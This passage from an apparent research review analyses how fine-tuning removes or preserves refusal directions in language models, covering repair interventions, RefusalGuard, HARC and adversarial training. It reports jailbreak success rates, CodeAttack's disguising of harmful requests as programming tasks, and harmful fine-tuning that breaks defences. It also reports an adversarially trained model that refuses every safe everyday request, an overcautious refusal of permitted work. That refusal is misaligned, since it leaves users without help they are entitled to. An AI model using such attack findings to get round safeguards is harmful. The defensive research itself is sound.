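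General damage could explain some of the results for the example-trained models. The Llama version's score on school mathematics problems fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, and the model solved none of the programming problems. A model this damaged might give unreliable harm ratings even if it still represented harm. It might also give less harmful replies after a reminder simply because the longer prompt disrupted its output further.

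Another difficulty, shown in the compliance column, is that the six models complied almost equally on the first two sets of requests but not on these other requests. Here the example-trained Llama model complied only 46% of the time. The reward-trained models, whose geometry was closest to the original, complied the most in both families.

### Restoring the original refusal direction

The most direct causal evidence comes from a repair test, which is an interchange intervention between two models. Kabir and Tiganj gave the same harmful prompt to an altered model and its original, then moved the altered model's state towards the original's along the original refusal direction $v$:

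$$h' = h_{\text{altered}} + \lambda\left(v^{\mathsf T}h_{\text{original}} - v^{\mathsf T}h_{\text{altered}}\right)v$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the altered model's state has the same component along $v$ as the original's. The researchers tried several layers and strengths, including strengths above 1, and reported the best result for each model. In both families, the repair restored many refusals in the direction-removed model, some in the reward-trained model, and almost none in the example-trained model.

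The repair's success in the direction-removed models is good evidence that their later layers still respond to the direction. This success is also expected, since the repair restores the direction that the edit removed.

The partial success in the reward-trained models is harder to interpret because the repair is smaller in a model that has kept more of the geometry. Suppose reward training lowers the toy model's second number for harmful prompts from 1 to 0.8, and changes the last step so that the model refuses only above 1.5. Restoring the number to 1 doesn't make the model refuse, and $\lambda$ has to exceed 3.5 before it does. If the number had stayed at 1, the repair would change nothing at any strength. A repair that restores little refusal could therefore mean that the refusal direction has lost much of its influence, or only that the repair hardly changed the state. Adding the same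 amount of the direction to every model would help distinguish these explanations.

The example-trained models had lost more of the geometry, so the repair should have moved their states further. It still failed, which suggests that the later layers had changed or that the models were too damaged to respond.

Reward training may reduce refusals partly by creating a general pressure to comply that outweighs the harm signal, but at least part of its effect must be specific to harmful requests. The reward-trained models complied with almost any request. When a prompt asked about something that doesn't exist, the Llama version invented information 97% of the time, up from 16% in the original model. Further training lowered this rate to 2%, but compliance with harmful requests fell only from 81% to 76%. If a single pressure caused both behaviors, both rates should have fallen sharply.

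### Penalising changes to a refusal subspace

The experiments above remove refusals and then examine the geometry. For some defences, researchers instead train a model to keep or strengthen the geometry and then check whether it refuses more. Such training is a kind of intervention on the geometry, but it is much less precise than changing a hidden state during a single run of the model. The most informative comparison is therefore between two training runs that differ only in the loss term that acts on the geometry.

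Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, provide such a comparison. Their method keeps all the original weights fixed and learns small edits to the hidden states at chosen layers. From the original model they estimate a subspace of a few dimensions associated with refusal, and they penalise any part of an edit that falls inside it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\ \mathbb{E}\left\lVert P\,(h' - h)\right\rVert^2$$

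Here $h$ and $h'$ are the states before and after the edit, $P$ projects onto the refusal subspace, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty does not apply to edits in other directions.

In Llama-3.1-8B, they trained the same edits with penalties of different strengths. "Alignment" is the average cosine between a harmful prompt's state and the part of it that lies in the subspace:

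| Penalty $\beta$ | Alignment | Attack success rate | Score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 41% | 78.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 27% | 77.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 17% | 77.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.84 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 7% | 74.9% |

Before training, the alignment was 0.91 and the attack success rate was 7%. The strongest penalty kept both almost unchanged but lowered scores on ordinary tasks by about three points. Because only $\beta$ varied, the comparison shows that limiting edits inside the subspace helps to preserve refusals. If training could have removed refusals just as easily by editing other directions, the penalty would have made little difference.

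This is consistent with the reward-trained models, which kept much of their geometry and still stopped refusing. Asif and Amiri held the weights that act on the states constant, so preserving the part of the state that those weights use to refuse should also preserve refusals. Reward training could change those weights.

It is less clear that the penalty protected refusal geometry in particular. An alignment of 0.91 means the subspace contained about 83% of the squared length of a harmful prompt's state. The refusal directions that Huang and colleagues measured in the same Llama model each contained only about 8%. A subspace that holds so much of the state probably includes components that harmful and harmless prompts share. Limiting changes to these shared components could preserve refusals by keeping the model's overall processing normal.

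A useful control would penalise edits in another subspace of the same size. A random subspace would be too easy a test, as in removal experiments. The control subspace should contain about as much of the states and the edits as the refusal subspace does, without separating harmful from harmless prompts. Asif and Amiri describe no such control.

The headline comparisons show larger effects but isolate the penalty less well. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama complied with 69% to 75% of harmful requests under a standard method, and with 1% to 2% under RefusalGuard. The standard method changes the weights, so the two methods differ in more than the penalty. Because the training examples were of compliance, a model could also stay safe in this test by learning little from them.

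Training on harmless medical questions avoids that second problem. The model trained with RefusalGuard evidently learned the task, since it answered 77.5% of the medical questions correctly, nearly as many as the 79.2% under the standard method. It complied with only 4% to 5% of harmful requests, compared with 33% to 38%. But the safety metrics don't include refusals of harmless requests, so some of the gain could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

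### Training harm and refusal directions to rise together

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, start from the finding that harm and refusal have partly separate directions, and try to join them. For each harmful prompt, their training adds the loss

$$\max\big(0,\ 0.5-\cos(h_{\text{inst}},v_{\text{harm}})\big)+\max\big(0,\ 0.5-\cos(h_{\text{post}},v_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $h_{\text{inst}}$ is the state at the last token of the instruction and $h_{\text{post}}$ is the state at a template token just after it. The loss is zero once both cosines reach 0.5. For harmless prompts, a similar loss pushes both cosines down to zero or below. The researchers apply the same kind of loss to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because they found that models often represent harm while writing a harmful reply even if they did not while processing the prompt.

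They call this coupling, but the loss adds its two parts together, so either can fall without the other. Neither part rewards the model for using the harm signal to produce the refusal signal. A model could satisfy the loss by detecting harm twice, through separate routes, so whether the training creates a causal link has to be tested.

The training also uses example refusals, together with a term that keeps the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts close to the original's. Chua and colleagues tested the parts in turn. The harmfulness scores below, from 0 to 1, average three kinds of jailbreak, and the refusal rates are for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones:

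| Training | Llama harmfulness | Llama harmless prompts refused | Qwen harmfulness | Qwen harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Example replies only | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Example refusals and output term | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| The same, with coupling at the prompt | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| The same, with coupling in the reply | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
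| The same, with coupling in both | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Adding both coupling losses roughly halved the harmfulness that remained after training on refusals and output probabilities. It also reduced refusals of harmless prompts, so the models had become more selective, not just more likely to refuse. But the training without coupling had already produced about 70% of the total fall in harmfulness in Llama and half of it in Qwen.

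The coupling losses also give the model a harmfulness label for every training prompt. This added supervision might improve refusals whichever directions the researchers chose, because later layers could learn to use any direction that reliably marked harmful prompts. They could test this by repeating the training with two random directions in place of the harm and refusal directions. If the random directions worked as well, the benefit would come from the added supervision rather than from the model's existing geometry.

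Results on CodeAttack, a jailbreak that disguises a harmful request as a programming task, hint that something besides the measured geometry may affect how harmful a model's replies are. Contrary to expectation, the states for these prompts still lay among those for harmless ones after the full training, both at the prompt and in the reply. Yet adding the coupling losses lowered the harmfulness score from 0.39 to 0.29 in Llama and from 0.49 to 0.34 in Qwen. The effect is small, though, and the plots show only two directions, so they could miss a relevant change in others.

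For most of the other prompts, the geometry and the behaviour changed together. After training, the harm and refusal directions were more closely aligned in the trained layers and those after them. States for two other kinds of jailbreak prompt moved towards those for openly harmful requests. This is consistent with the new geometry causing the refusals, but training could also have produced the two changes separately. A better test would be to remove the harm direction from the prompt's states in both the original and trained models. If coupling made refusal depend more on the harm representation, the removal should end a larger share of refusals in the trained model.

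Chua and colleagues also report that further training on only about 160 harmful examples broke the defence, perhaps because the method changes such a small part of the hidden state. If the harm and refusal directions stayed aligned after that training, the model would have kept the new geometry but lost the refusals that geometry was meant to produce.

### Models that refuse everything

A model can become more resistant to jailbreaks without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, compared ordinary training of Mistral-7B on example conversations with adversarial training. The adversarial training also taught the model to refuse a pool of jailbreak prompts, which the researchers updated as the model changed.

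At several points they looked for the harmful-minus-safe direction that seemed best able to control refusal. They judged this from the effect of adding or removing each candidate on the model's internal states, and excluded any whose removal substantially changed its output on safe prompts. Attack success is for one fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and the safe prompts resemble harmful ones:

| Training step | Attack success, adversarial training | Safe prompts refused, adversarial training | Layer of the best direction, adversarial training | Attack success, ordinary training |
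|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 100% | 23 | 50.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% | 24 | 57.0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 66.4% | 0 | 58.8% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 22.8% | 0 | 57.8% |

At steps 50 and 100, the adversarially trained model refused every attack, but it also refused every safe prompt. At step 50, it refused all 60 requests in a separate set that included everyday help, writing and coding. Its states still separated harmful from safe prompts along a high-scoring direction in the late layers, but since it refused both kinds, this difference had no effect on whether it refused.

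By step 500 the model answered most safe prompts, though three annotators judged only a quarter of its replies to the 60 requests clearly helpful. It had also become vulnerable again. New attacks designed for that version succeeded up to 61% of the time, compared with 25% for the fixed set of attacks.

Between steps 100 and 250, the best direction for control moved from a late layer to layer 0. Lan and colleagues point out that late layers can keep separating harmful from safe prompts after they stop providing the best direction. A researcher who monitored only that separation could therefore miss the move. The new direction was also a much weaker candidate for control, scoring 1.13, compared with 1.84 at step 100.

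The size of the geometric change was a poor guide to safety. By step 500, the main harmful-minus-safe directions had turned by up to 53° under ordinary training and 43° under adversarial training, but the adversarially trained model was safer. The two angles aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers measured each from a different starting checkpoint and used a separate set of candidate directions for each kind of training. They also studied only one model, with one random seed.

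Removing a refusal direction usually makes a model comply more, but in their experiments it made the adversarially trained model refuse more. At step 500, removing the best direction lowered attack success from 25% to 0.3% and raised refusals of safe prompts from 23% to 36%. Removing three directions from the same layer stopped every attack in the fixed set, but the model then refused 97% of safe prompts.

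Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that a small set of directions controls refusal but is tied to the model's usefulness. Removing the directions could have this effect if the states for both kinds of prompt lie below zero along the direction, as in one of the shifted toy models. It could also have this effect by damaging the model. Removing directions at layer 0 distorts the input to every later layer, and a model trained so heavily to refuse might refuse whatever it cannot interpret.

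At step 50, an earlier checkpoint, removing three directions ended all refusals of safe prompts and let no attack succeed, but it damaged the model so severely that its replies to all 60 ordinary requests were empty or nonsensical. Removing random directions could show whether the extra refusals at step 500 came from removing the chosen directions or from any disturbance to layer 0, but the paper reports no such test.
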